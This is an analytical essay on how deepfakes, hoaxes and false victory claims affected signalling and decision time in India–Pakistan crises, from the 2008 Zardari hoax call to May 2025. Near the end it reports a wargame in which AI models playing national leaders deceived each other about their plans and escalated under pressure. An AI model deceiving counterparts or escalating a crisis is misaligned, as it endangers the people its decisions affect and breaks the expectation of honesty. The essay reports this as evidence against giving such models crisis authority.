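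### When a recording of a commander was an index

In May 1999, during the Kargil war in Kashmir, Indian intelligence recorded telephone calls between Pakistan's army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, who was visiting Beijing, and his chief of general staff in Rawalpindi. India released the recordings in June to show that the Pakistani army was directing the fighters, whom Pakistan described as Kashmiri militants. The calls were an index because neither man had meant India to hear them, and because India would have needed impersonators who could sound like both generals and talk convincingly about the operation to fake them.

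Voice cloning removes most of the difficulty of faking a recording. Anyone with a sample of a general's speeches can now make a recording of him ordering an attack or asking for a truce. An observer should learn little from such a clip, because it would sound much the same whether or not he had said the words. In Jervis's terms, the recording has changed from an index to a signal, and the observer may not know who sent it. A report from Brookings (2023), a Washington think tank, advises armed forces to assume that rivals can produce convincing audio and video of any official, leader or soldier. It recommends systems that can authenticate public and private messages in real time.

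How a recording reaches the listener still affects how far it can be trusted. An agency that taps a military telephone line has better evidence than one that finds a clip on X, because a forger would have to get the fake onto the line. A video on ISPR's own channel is good evidence of what ISPR wants to say, unless hackers have taken over the channel. Fakes do the most harm to evidence that a government shows to outsiders. If India released the Musharraf calls today, Pakistan could say that India had cloned the voices, and few foreign governments could check without seeing how India had obtained the recordings.

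### What each government could have misread in May 2025

India called its strikes of 7 May "measured" and "non-escalatory", but it could have said this whatever its intentions were. Pakistan's army had better evidence of restraint, because it could confirm from what the missiles had hit that India had avoided Pakistani military targets. Some of the targets were deep in Punjab, which showed that India was willing to go further than it had in 2016 or 2019.

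The next night several Indian television channels reported that Pakistani cities had fallen and that the navy had attacked Karachi, while stories of a coup in Pakistan spread on X. If Pakistan's leaders had taken these stories as a guide to Indian aims, they would have concluded that India was fighting to break up their country, rather than to punish armed groups as it said.

False reports about Pakistan were unlikely to deceive its leaders about the facts, which they could easily check. The army chief knew whether there had been a coup, and the navy knew whether Karachi's port was on fire. But the reports could still have misled them about India's intentions. A Pakistani officer might have wondered why Indian channels were preparing their viewers for a conquest, and why no Indian ministry corrected them, when the information ministry had told the same channels in April what not to broadcast.

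Ruhee Neog, director of the Institute of Peace and Conflict Studies, an Indian think tank, argues in *A Live-Streamed Crisis* that when a government loses control of information, its signals to its own public, other governments and its adversary can become confused. She thinks governments have not yet lost that control during crises, and she names no Pakistani official who mistook a television report for Indian policy. During the fighting, she relied only on official Indian briefings while watching what came out of the Pakistani establishment. That is a sensible way to filter out television, and Pakistani officials could also rely on the Indian briefings. The Indian strikes on Pakistani air bases are enough to explain Pakistan's largest attack, which came within hours of them.

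Fake admissions of defeat are harder for a government to check than fake claims about losses, because they concern the other side's state of mind. India's air force had its own evidence on whether it had shot down two JF-17s, so the Chaudhry deepfake could not easily fool it about the jets. But radar could not show whether the Pakistani army wanted to stop fighting, and in the clip the general also urged India to choose dialogue. An Indian leader who believed it could have concluded that Pakistan was ready for a truce, or that it was weak enough to be worth hitting again. The fake audio of Shehbaz Sharif conceding defeat could be read in the same two ways. Because such fakes could lead a rival government to opposite conclusions, they are a poor way to influence it, though they may still cheer up the public in the country they show winning.

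Pakistani users on X repeated a story that Indian soldiers had raised a white flag in surrender on the Line of Control. CSOH's researchers classed the story as false. In *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink* (2025), Nabiya Khan, one of those researchers, lists fabricated footage of Indian soldiers surrendering among the most damaging material of the crisis.

Under the laws of war, a white flag means that the side showing it wants to talk, not necessarily to surrender. Soldiers on the Line of Control have used it to recover their dead. Anyone can raise one, but the signal works because the other side would soon stop holding its fire for an army that abused it. The white-flag story of May 2025 didn't interfere with this directly, since the Pakistani soldiers opposite any Indian post could see whether there was a flag. The risk is that local commanders will hesitate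 to raise a real one if they expect the other side to film it and broadcast it as a surrender, though there is no evidence that this happened in May 2025.

Official statements did more documented damage to signals between the two governments than fakes did. Pakistan's denial of its drone attacks made India's reply in kind look like new aggression, and Pakistan's foreign minister and ISPR contradicted each other about whether the two sides were talking.

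### The nuclear tweet of December 2016

The best-documented case of a South Asian minister answering a fabricated threat involved Pakistan and Israel, not India. On 20 December 2016 a website called AWD News published a story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria, according to Scroll.in's *Fake news story about Israel threatening Pakistan with nuclear attack irks Islamabad*. The forgery was poor. Dunya News' *Khawaja Asif makes nuclear threat against Israel* (2016) pointed out that it quoted Moshe Yaalon, who had resigned as defence minister in May, and did not mention his successor, Avigdor Lieberman. Israel also neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so a minister would hardly have threatened to use them in a press quotation.

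On 23 December Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, who held the post again in 2025, responded on Twitter that his Israeli counterpart was threatening nuclear retaliation and that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry replied on Twitter the next day that Yaalon had never made the statement, as TRT World's *Pakistani defence minister falls victim to fake news* reported. Asif later deleted the tweet, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks.

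The case shows that a senior official of a nuclear power can mistake a crude fabrication for a real signal and answer it in public. Lack of time does not explain the error, because the story was three days old and an aide could have discovered within minutes that Yaalon was no longer in office. The forger did not need a cloned voice, since the text confirmed something Asif was apparently ready to believe about Israel.

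Asif's tweet is weaker evidence of how a state would act. He did not control the nuclear arsenal, and there is no sign that either country moved any forces. A tweet also commits a government to little, and Israel treated this one that way by correcting the record. NTI worries about a similar incident during a diplomatic crisis, when the other government might have reasons to take the tweet seriously. India would have had such reasons in May 2025, because Pakistani aircraft were already in action. The closest case from that month is the fake *Daily Telegraph* page, but Pakistan's foreign minister cited it five days after the ceasefire, as a boast.

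### Whether false victories make people want more force

A fake can affect a government without fooling its officials if it fools enough voters. The argument is that people who hear that their army is winning, or that the enemy has committed a new outrage, want their leaders to go further. Leaders who would have preferred to stop then find stopping too politically risky.

Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas (2020) give the standard statement of this case for nuclear states in *Retweets to Midnight*. They cite research on Chinese opinion to show that publics strongly disapprove of leaders who do nothing when another state provokes them. They expect social media to strengthen that reaction and press leaders into acting sooner than is wise. They concede that extrapolating from psychological experiments to national opinion is "suggestive, but not dispositive", and that social media may only reveal opinions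 people already held.

Nabiya Khan applies a similar argument to May 2025. In her account, a false claim spreads on X, a journalist picks it up, a channel broadcasts it, and users post the broadcast back on X as proof. She argues that such stories then embolden military responses and "close off diplomatic exits". The circulation is well documented, for example in the Karachi reports. But she infers the effect on military decisions from social media posts, which contain no evidence about what ministers or generals decided.

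This pressure would also differ from Fearon's audience costs. A leader who makes a public threat chooses to make backing down politically harder, and the rival can see it happen. When a television channel promises the fall of Islamabad, backing down may become harder without the leader's consent. The rival can't tell whether the anger online comes from real voters, paid accounts or a government that wants to look cornered. Such pressure may limit a leader's options without sending a useful signal.

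Several studies bear on how the public responds to this kind of material, but none measures leaders' choices. The most detailed survey work comes from Pakistan. Mir and Siddiqui (2022) commissioned a telephone survey of 2,373 people in December 2020 and January 2021 for *Losing Facts to Fiction*, a United States Institute of Peace report. Their figures on belief come from 564 respondents who were not part of an experiment within the survey. Of these, 62% believed the false claim that Pakistan could destroy the United States with nuclear weapons within minutes, and 67% believed the false claim that Pakistan regularly ranks among the world's most peaceful countries. Only 22% believed the true statement that India gave thousands of medical visas to Pakistanis.

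Knowing more about politics did not protect people. 79% of those who could name Pakistan's president believed the claim about peacefulness, compared with 61% of those who could not. Mir and Siddiqui also found no meaningful link between using social media and believing falsehoods. The sample was 84% male, partly because fewer women own mobile phones.

A public that overrates its army might well be quicker to demand force, and Mir and Siddiqui say such beliefs probably feed hawkish policy. Their own experiments did not support this. In a face-to-face survey of 1,500 people a year later, a third of the respondents saw flattering tweets about Pakistan from a fake account in a Western woman's name, a third saw the same tweets along with evidence that the account was fake, and the rest saw nonpolitical tweets. The three groups gave similar answers to political questions, including what policy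 Pakistan should adopt towards India.

That result is a reason to doubt that every patriotic falsehood makes people more warlike. But the tweets mostly praised Pakistan's scenery, its tourism and its treatment of women, and there was no fighting at the time. A false report that the air force has just destroyed an enemy base might have a stronger effect. Mir and Siddiqui also warn that nationalism was already so strong among their respondents that the tweets may have had little room to increase it.

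Proximity to the fighting may affect what people believe. In *Seeing is Disbelieving*, Silverman (2024) uses evidence from the American drone campaign in Pakistan, the war against Islamic State in Iraq and the Syrian civil war to argue that people readily believe falsehoods that favour their own side, but become harder to fool when their safety depends on accurate information. That would help explain why viewers far from the border could enjoy false reports that Karachi was burning while people in Karachi filmed themselves drinking tea.

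It would also mean that the voters best able to judge a false claim of victory are a small minority, since most Indians and Pakistanis live far from the Line of Control. But living nearby doesn't protect people from every falsehood. During a blackout, a friend of Neog's in Jammu, close to the border, wrote in a panic. People in WhatsApp groups there were telling others to hoard supplies, although neither food nor fuel was running short. Unlike false claims of victory, these rumours frightened people rather than flattering them, and nobody could easily check them in the dark.

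Silverman's argument suggests that leaders should be harder to fool than television viewers, because they have the most at stake and the best information. This extends research on ordinary people to leaders, and Asif's tweet shows that leaders can still be fooled.

There is much more data on how people talked about the crises. In *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026) analysed 305,217 comments from ten Reddit communities, six focused on India, one on Pakistan and three on world news or defence. The comments covered six crises or turning points, from the Pulwama bombing to Operation Sindoor. A language model labelled each comment's subject and mood.

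Few comments about military matters were positive, but the positive ones from both sides often expressed pride in the armed forces. After adjusting for the type of crisis and of comment, Khare and colleagues estimated that 9.4% of comments about military matters were positive in the Indian communities, 8.2% in the Pakistani one and 5.0% in the general ones. Markers of pride in one's own side, such as "we" or "our", appeared in 52.2% of the positive comments in the Indian communities, 47.6% in the Pakistani one and 33.8% in the general ones, where praise was more often for de-escalation.

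In a rough comparison of the Reddit data, the mix of subjects and moods after the Pulwama bombing in 2019 was nearly the same as during Operation Sindoor. On the scale that Khare and colleagues used, where 0 means identical, the two crises were 0.0074 apart, while Pulwama and the revocation of Kashmir's special status later in 2019 were 0.2058 apart. Voice-cloning and image-generating tools became widely available between Pulwama and Operation Sindoor, so the similarity is evidence against the idea that synthetic media transformed the public mood. The evidence is weak because such broad categories would miss many changes.

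In Khare and colleagues' data, negative comments fell from 68.0% to 62.7% of the total around the days of fighting in May 2025, then rose to 66.8%. False reports of victory may have improved the mood for a few days, but so may real strikes, and the researchers did not record whether commenters had seen any fakes. Their data included only one Pakistani community, and 96.5% of the comments showed no sign of Hindi or Urdu, so they captured little from the audience of Hindi and Urdu television.

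### Whether false victories help both sides to stop

Sadanand Dhume argued that false beliefs had made peace easier in the Balakot crisis, because leaders find it easier to stop fighting after a victory than after a defeat. If each public trusts its own side's account of a battle, both leaders can claim victory and stop, even though they can't both have won.

Past crises fit this argument fairly well. Pakistan's denial of the 2016 raid spared it from having to retaliate, and in 2019 and 2025 each government gave its public a version of events in which it had won. If the Indian government had confirmed its aircraft losses on 7 May 2025, it might have faced calls to avenge them. If Pakistan's commanders themselves believed that they had seriously damaged Indian bases, the mistake could have made it easier for them to accept a ceasefire.

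Jervis noted that excessive military optimism often accompanies the outbreak of war, and is especially dangerous in leaders who also think diplomacy will fail. A government that believes it is winning may stop because it thinks it has done enough, or continue because it thinks victory is close. Jablanski and colleagues describe officials who came to believe their own side's stories. For example, Russian state sources spread a false claim that American missile defences in Poland and Romania could house nuclear missiles aimed at Russia's leaders, and Russian arms control negotiators later insisted it was true.

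The cases that favour Dhume's argument all involve claims or silences that governments controlled. A ministry can claim a victory big enough to satisfy the public and small enough to end the war, but it can't set the size of victories that television channels and influencers invent. Viewers who had heard that Karachi had been destroyed and that Islamabad had fallen could reasonably ask on 10 May why their government had stopped fighting.

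After Vikram Misri, India's foreign secretary, announced the ceasefire for India, online users abused him and his daughter, and he locked his account on X. Nabiya Khan attributes the abuse to people who had believed in India's military dominance and suddenly had to make sense of the truce. That is plausible, though some of them may simply have wanted the war to go on, or have resented Trump for announcing its end first. The abuse is the clearest sign from the crisis that false claims of victory can increase the backlash against a ceasefire. But it was aimed at a civil servant after the decision had been made, and the ceasefire held.

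India's government could probably withstand that damage because its own version of events, with terrorists killed and air bases damaged, was still a victory. The same advantage weakens its threats at the start of the next crisis because, in Fearon's account, threats are believable only if voters will notice and punish a retreat. Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Information Disorder and Global Politics*, argue that false and fragmented information makes it harder for democratic voters to hold leaders to account, which erodes the advantage democracies have in crisis bargaining. They add that scholars still disagree about how much misinformation changes what people think.

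If Morse and Pratt are right, India could lose more from this than Pakistan, whose army depends less on voters. Since May 2025 India has said it will treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war. Pakistan's generals have less reason to fear that threat if they think the Indian public would accept a token strike as a triumph. India might then need to strike harder to convince them.

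## How much time leaders have and whether fakes shorten it

A false signal does less harm when the government that receives it has time to check it. Decision time is the period between when leaders learn of an event and when they can no longer choose a response. In India–Pakistan crises, officers may have minutes or seconds to judge an incoming missile, while ministers usually have hours or days to decide whether to retaliate for an attack.

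### Minutes for a missile, days for a reply

The BrahMos, a cruise missile that India developed with Russia, flies at about 0.95 kilometres a second and covers 400 kilometres in about seven minutes. Defenders may get much less warning, because the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from radars on the ground. If the missile flies 15 metres above flat land, a radar on a 20-metre mast can first detect it at about 34 kilometres, which leaves 36 seconds. A radar on an aircraft can detect it from much further away.

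Exposing a fake takes far longer than the missile's seven-minute flight. About a day after the Chaudhry clip appeared, BOOM published an expert's confirmation that it was a deepfake. If somebody posted a fake at launch, the missile would land before most people had seen the post or anybody had debunked it.

Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, gave the best-known account of how little time a missile leaves. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* (2025) reports that he told a Pakistani news channel the military had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether a BrahMos that India fired at the Nur Khan air base might carry a nuclear warhead. He said people on the Pakistani side could have misunderstood and launched the first nuclear weapon of a global war.

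His figure is physically plausible. A BrahMos covers 28 to 43 kilometres in that time, which is roughly the distance at which a ground radar would first detect it. But Sanaullah is a politician and was speaking almost eight weeks after the strike. In the remarks NDTV quotes, he does not say how he knew, or that any commander had considered a nuclear launch. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, an essay on the effect of fast missiles on crises, describes such figures as unverified perceptions. Sanaullah was also talking about the speed of a real missile and did not mention fakes.

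The doubt about the warhead is reasonable, because radar cannot show whether it is conventional or nuclear. India classifies the BrahMos as a conventional weapon, but CISS, a Pakistani think tank, argues that its payload of 200 to 300 kilograms is enough for a compact nuclear warhead.

Even so, Pakistan did not have to choose a response within 45 seconds. Leaders must decide before impact only if the impact would destroy their ability to respond, and one missile aimed at one air base could not do that to a country with about 170 warheads. Once the missile had exploded, Pakistan's commanders knew it was not nuclear. They would have been under much more pressure to fire first if they had believed that dozens of missiles were heading for their nuclear forces.

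Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI argue that short flight times between neighbours such as India and Pakistan increase the pressure to answer a suspected nuclear attack, although a government may also hold back because fallout could drift onto its own territory. They expect decision time to shrink further as militaries use AI to detect threats and recommend responses, but their argument does not involve fakes.

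Retaliation for a militant attack usually takes much longer. India struck 12 days after Pulwama and 15 days after Pahalgam, which gave its leaders time to argue about what to hit. General Chauhan described some of those arguments in an August 2026 lecture, according to The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff's porous account of Operation Sindoor* (2026). The military chiefs had planned to rely on drones and precision-guided artillery shells. After Modi said he wanted something "big", the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, insisted on adding Jaish-e-Muhammad's headquarters at Bahawalpur to the targets, and only the air force could reach it.

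Once the fighting had started, leaders had hours at most. In the same lecture, Chauhan said that Pakistan had telephoned at about 10 am on 10 May to ask for talks. The head of the Indian air force then asked him whether to strike Sargodha, another Pakistani air base, and he replied "Go ahead", The Week (2026) reported. Pakistan's military denies that it asked for a ceasefire. Chauhan could not have learned from radar whether Pakistan really wanted to stop. A fake could do most harm to decisions like this, which must be made quickly and depend on the other side's intentions.

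### Which decisions a fake can influence

Missile warning relies on radars and, in a few countries, satellites. A fake video on X cannot make a missile appear on radar, so it can affect the warning only by influencing the people who interpret the data.

Technology for Global Security and Nautilus Institute's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019) describes an October 2018 workshop where researchers discussed this problem. The organisers assumed that no nuclear commander would act on social media posts alone, but admitted that this might be wrong. They expected posts to matter when sensor data were already ambiguous and a little extra evidence could change an assessment from no attack to a possible attack.

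To take a made-up example, suppose an ambiguous radar reading is 50 times as likely during a nuclear attack as at other times. On a quiet day, an officer might put the odds of an attack at 1 to 10,000. The reading would raise them to 1 to 200, so it would still almost certainly be a false alarm. If the officer had just heard a convincing recording of an enemy commander ordering a nuclear strike, the starting odds might be 1 to 100. The same reading would then raise them to 1 to 2, or a one-in-three chance of attack. A fake recording could have this effect only if the officer heard it before judging the reading and believed it.

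Ambiguous readings are common enough that such a coincidence is possible. The American warning system produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or almost three a week. The workshop's organisers noted that the US command responsible for nuclear forces displayed Twitter feeds beside missile tracks. They did not know how much weight its officers gave the posts, and it is not publicly known whether Indian or Pakistani warning centres have a similar display.

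Fakes can affect the longer decisions in more ways. A false report that the other side is about to attack makes the deadline seem closer. Staff who have to check false reports have less time for other work, and false claims of victory may add to public pressure on leaders to act. But fakes could also slow decisions, because leaders who have learned to distrust what they hear may wait for confirmation.

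At a security conference in Singapore on 31 May 2025, Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, said countering false narratives had taken up 15% of the military's time during the fighting. News reports differ on what the 15% referred to. Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Narratives Consumed 15% of Army's Time During Operation Sindoor* (2025) calls it the army's "operational bandwidth", StratNews Global calls it operational time, and The Wire applies it to the armed forces as a whole. The figure sounds like a rough estimate rather than a measurement.

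Taken literally, 15% of a day is 3.6 hours. That would be a serious loss if it came out of commanders' time for choosing targets, but a minor one if it fell on press officers, whose job includes answering false stories. Chauhan's other remarks suggest that countering fakes did not rush his decisions. He said that India had preferred to rely on verified facts even if this slowed its public responses, according to Firstpost's *Countering fake narratives took Army's 15% of time during Op Sindoor* (2025), and StratNews Global reported his claim that India had full operational clarity. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the 15% figure also came from him and is no better evidence that fakes left commanders short of time.

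Deccan Chronicle reported that most of the false narratives came from Pakistan, while The Wire noted that many of the people spreading falsehoods were in India. If Indian television spread much of the false material, India's own media caused some of the armed forces' lost time.

### The hoax call to President Zardari, 2008

The best-documented case of a fake changing military orders in South Asia was a hoax phone call that used no AI. On the evening of 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen attacked Mumbai, a man called Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and claimed to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. Zardari was conciliatory, but the caller threatened military action unless Pakistan immediately moved against the people behind the attack, according to Dawn, which broke the story about a week later.

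The president's staff should have written down the caller's number and message, consulted the foreign ministry, involved the diplomatic missions and then called back. Some senior staff skipped these steps and put the call through because the situation was so tense.

Many people in the presidency concluded that India was preparing for war. Pakistan's prime minister hurried back to Islamabad from Lahore. The government sent the air force chief's plane to Delhi to collect Pakistan's foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, though he already had a seat on a flight home that evening. The air force went to its highest alert, and on Saturday morning jets carrying live ammunition patrolled over Islamabad and Rawalpindi. Security officials told reporters the next 24 to 48 hours would be critical, and one said Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.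 A diplomat who knew about the calls told Reuters that Dawn's report was true.

The correction came through Washington. Pakistani officials telephoned the US government, and the secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, called Mukherjee in the middle of the night. He told her he had not spoken to Zardari. By late Saturday evening, about 24 hours after the hoax, the alarm had subsided. The hoaxer had also tried to reach Rice, but American checks on callers stopped him.

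According to NDTV's summary of her memoir, Rice had trouble reaching Mukherjee and began to fear that he was avoiding her because India was about to attack. He eventually called back from his constituency, where he was campaigning, and asked whether he would be outside New Delhi if India were about to launch a war. For a few hours, a minister being busy or away could thus have looked like further evidence that the hoax was true.

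The two governments went on disputing the call in public. On 6 December Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, insisted that officials had verified the call and that the caller's number belonged to the Indian foreign ministry. Dawn noted that she avoided the question of whether the caller was Mukherjee. The next day Mukherjee said he had not made the call and had first heard about it from "third countries", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008).

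Leaked American cables reported in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* show that an Indian official added to the confusion. On 1 December, Gaitri Kumar, who handled relations with the Americas at the foreign ministry, wrongly told US diplomats that Mukherjee had phoned Zardari. India's national security adviser denied this the same day, and Kumar corrected herself two days later. The US ambassador suspected that Kumar had been misled by talking points that Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari called.

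A year later investigators told Dawn that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant jailed in Pakistan over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. He first called Mukherjee's office from his cell in Hyderabad, using a mobile phone with a British SIM card, and claimed to be Zardari. The operator began to verify his identity and promised the minister would get in touch. Sheikh then called Zardari, pretending to be Mukherjee, and afterwards called the army chief, General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani.

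The investigators believed the call from the Indian ministry's number was India checking on the man claiming to be Zardari. If India called the presidency to check, that would explain the number Rehman cited. But the investigators were anonymous, and the military's spokesman said he found the story unbelievable. The Hindu reports that Sheikh was in a Karachi prison at the time, probably because he was in Karachi by the time Dawn named him.

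The hoax may not have been the only cause of the alarm, because Mukherjee really did telephone Qureshi the same evening. Dawn's sources said that Mukherjee described the conversation to Rice as cordial, and Qureshi said publicly that he had received no threat. But in Rice's memoir, Mukherjee says he told Qureshi that Pakistan was leaving India "no choice but to go to war". If Rice's account is right, Pakistan's leaders heard a real warning and a fake threat within hours of each other, and the real warning would have made the fake threat easier to believe.

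The hoax made Pakistan's leaders think that an attack might be hours away when India was not preparing one. They put the air force on alert, but no account mentions any change to the nuclear forces. Fact-checkers could not have helped, because the call was private. The hoaxer did not need a perfect imitation, because Zardari had little chance of recognising the wrong voice. According to Kumar, he and Mukherjee had never spoken by phone and had last talked, informally, in May. Voice cloning would be more useful for deceiving somebody who knew the speaker well, but calling back to check would still defeat it.

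### The claim that fakes nearly caused a nuclear confrontation

Two SIPRI researchers have made the most widely reported claims about fakes and nuclear danger in May 2025. One of them, Matt Korda, said in June 2025 that strikes on nuclear-related military sites, combined with "third-party disinformation", had "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". The headline of ThePrint's report, *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* (2025), is stronger than this quotation supports, because Korda spoke only of a risk. He attributed that risk to both the strikes and the disinformation, and he was referring to a nuclear crisis, which is not the same as nuclear war.

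Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, puts more weight on AI. He argues that falsehoods made with AI "could easily have spiralled" into a longer war and possibly a nuclear confrontation between the two countries, but he cites no source for that sentence. His next two sentences cite an article in *The Diplomat* on the "carnival of sensationalism" in the media and a *Times of India* report on Chauhan's 15% remark. These sources cover how much false content there was and how much work it caused. Wan cites nothing about what any leader believed or ordered. He also warns that future disinformation could "more successfully" obscure events on the battlefield, which implies that it had limited success in 2025.

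For a fake to cause a nuclear confrontation, five things have to happen:

1. The fake circulates while the crisis is under way.
2. It reaches leaders or the people who advise them.
3. They believe it.
4. They change military orders because of it.
5. Nobody corrects it before those orders have dangerous effects.

If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, a single fake would complete the chain about 3% of the time. With twenty such fakes, the chance that at least one completed it would be 47%, if their chances were independent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who look at one clip may find the danger remote even when the flood of clips is alarming. Independence is doubtful, however. If leaders trust their own radars and officers over the internet, nearly all the fakes will fail for the same reason, and adding more will hardly raise the risk.

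There is ample evidence that fakes circulated in May 2025 and that some reached senior people. An Indian cabinet minister shared the false Karachi picture, and Pakistan's foreign minister cited the fake *Daily Telegraph* page. Both men seem to have believed the fakes. But each fake flattered the minister's own country, and neither contained a nuclear threat. A leader who believes such a fake may become overconfident, but has no reason to fear an imminent nuclear attack.

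There is no public evidence that a fake changed any order. Pakistan's National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear arsenal, reportedly met on the morning of 10 May, a few hours after India struck Nur Khan and other air bases. Those strikes were reason enough for the prime minister to summon it, or to let it be known that he had. Attributing the announcement to a fake would require evidence that the strikes alone would not have prompted it.

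India's military leaders deny that there was a nuclear danger. The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pakistan nuclear clash* reports Wan's claim alongside a statement by General Dwivedi, the Indian army chief, on 13 January 2026. He said that nuclear weapons had not come up in the talks between the two countries' Directors General of Military Operations, and that only Pakistani politicians had used nuclear rhetoric. Chauhan had said in Singapore that talk of nuclear war "lacks logic".

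Dwivedi was describing what Pakistan's army told India's over the DGMO hotline. His denial counts against the idea that Pakistan made a nuclear threat there, but it cannot settle whether Pakistan's leaders considered one, because he could not know everything they discussed among themselves. India also wants to be free to strike Pakistan again without foreign governments treating each strike as a step towards nuclear war, so it has an interest in playing down the danger. Pakistan has the opposite interest, and Sanaullah's remarks served it.

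Public corrections in May 2025 took hours or days, often too long to stop a fast-moving decision. But leaders did not have to wait for fact-checkers, because the two armies could telephone each other and Marco Rubio was passing messages between the governments. In 2008, however, a correction made by telephone still took about a day.

Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) argue in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that a fake can be dangerous even if nobody believes it, because it need only create "enough uncertainty that caution feels like weakness". But doubt can also lead to caution, since a commander who is unsure whether a recording is genuine has a reason to check before acting. Nazir and Imtiaz give no example of a commander who acted because of such doubt.

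### The supposed recording of a nuclear alert

Nazir and Imtiaz also describe the one fake that would closely fit the nuclear claim. They write that AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated in the hours after India's strikes of 10 May 2025, and that it spread faster than any intelligence service could verify it. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research body, published their paper in June 2026.

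Nazir and Imtiaz's source for the recording is a July 2025 opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia*. Its author, Adan Mirza, a doctoral candidate in Islamabad, writes that fake audio messages of this kind were "shared widely" and spread panic across the region. Mirza does not name the commander, quote the words, link to a copy or cite a fact-check. Nazir and Imtiaz add no evidence, and they drop the qualifications a reader might have expected from an opinion article. Their paper could now make the story appear to have a second source.

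The story of a nuclear recording may have grown out of the Chaudhry deepfake, which showed a senior Pakistani officer making an alarming announcement, although he was admitting to the loss of two jets and urging India to talk. Or a nuclear recording may have circulated on WhatsApp, where it would have left little public trace. But the published evidence is one writer's assertion, repeated by two others, which is not enough to show that fakes brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

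### Radiation rumours and a real hit on the Kirana Hills

When rumours spread of a strike and a radiation leak in the Kirana Hills, the Indian air force denied the strike. Fifteen months later, in his August 2026 lecture, Chauhan said that an Indian weapon had probably landed in the hills by accident.

Deccan Chronicle reported that India had sent loitering munitions to Sargodha, about 10 kilometres south of the hills, to find Pakistani radars. These drones circle until they find a target, then dive into it. They could fly for about two hours and came down wherever they were if they had found nothing. One "must have come and hit one of those hills", Chauhan said, which could explain the smoke in pictures shown by Pakistani media.

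This was his inference, and others read the event differently. Dhruv Katoch, a retired Indian major general, accepted that India had not meant to hit the hills but said the impact had been very accurate, according to IANS's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026). Katoch also believed the United States became seriously concerned only afterwards. The timing is weak evidence that the impact caused this concern, because India hit Nur Khan and several other bases on the same night. The Caravan's critique of the lecture describes the site as nuclear infrastructure and treats the hit as a warning about inadvertent escalation, in which one side crosses the other's threshold without meaning to.

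The rumours therefore seem to have combined a true report of a hit with a false report of a leak. Anyone who dismissed the whole story because the radiation documents were fake would have been wrong about the hit. The false part also came too late to shorten anyone's decision time on 10 May, because the "medical emergency" posts, with their forged letter, appeared around midnight on 12 May, more than two days after the ceasefire.

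For Pakistan's commanders, the munition was more dangerous than a deepfake. If it did hit the hills, soldiers could report the explosion, but they could not tell from the damage whether India had aimed at a nuclear site or a drone had run out of flight time. The commanders would have learned less from a deepfake and had better reasons to distrust it. Korda's comment, which put the strikes ahead of the disinformation, fits this case better than Wan's does.

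### Scenario exercises and wargames

Few real crises involve both fakes and nuclear alerts, so analysts have used fictional ones. At the October 2018 workshop, small groups developed four scenarios set in 2021 in which social media misled a nuclear-armed government, then looked for a way to stop the escalation to war.

The story about India and Pakistan lasts a week. Offshoots of Islamic State announce online that they have stolen two Pakistani nuclear weapons. Terrorists hijack a tanker of liquefied gas, steer it towards the Indian city of Chennai and seize the control room of a nearby nuclear plant. Social media users blame a Pakistani handler, without evidence, for an attempt to assassinate India's prime minister. After an explosion devastates the plant, posts from a Pakistani submarine crew to their families suggest that the submarine is about to sail with nuclear weapons. India puts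 its air force and missile force on high alert, and Pakistan's prime minister threatens nuclear retaliation in a tweet.

The group proposed that social media companies slow down inflammatory posts and let through messages from approved scientists and officials while the governments talked privately. Its members admitted that this might not work, and that it would do little if only one platform took part.

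Much of the danger in the story comes from real events and threats, and news of them spreads quickly on social media. The crew's posts may even be accurate. The terrorists' claim about the stolen weapons and the assassination story are the nearest equivalents to the fakes of May 2025, but both unfold over days, so governments could check them. The exercise is useful for finding weak points, such as a platform with nobody to call in government, but it cannot show how likely such a crisis is, because the participants wrote the escalation into the story.

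The workshop's report also mentions an actual case with a milder outcome. In September 2017 a false message announced the evacuation of American civilians from South Korea, which could have looked like preparation for war with the North. US Forces Korea quickly put out its own message, and the alarm died down.

*Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) introduces three hypothetical cases by the security analyst Herb Lin, in which AI-made falsehoods shape what leaders perceive, contaminate intelligence and confuse the signals that nuclear powers send each other. Lin expects AI to overload analysts and leave leaders less time to decide. According to Nazir and Imtiaz, one of the cases is a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, which have very few channels for checking a suspicious message. India and Pakistan have more, so Lin's conclusions may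 not apply to them.

Nazir and Imtiaz also cite a wargame from early 2026 in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played national leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models deceived each other about their plans, escalated under pressure and never chose to accommodate the other side. This is evidence against letting such models make decisions in a crisis, but it shows little about whether a human leader would fall for a fake.

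A more direct test would give two groups of experienced officers the same crisis and the same radar data, and show the fakes to only one group. Researchers could measure whether that group decided sooner, spent longer checking or chose a more forceful response. The 2018 workshop, Lin's scenarios and the game between AI models did not include this comparison.

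## Checking what is real during the fighting

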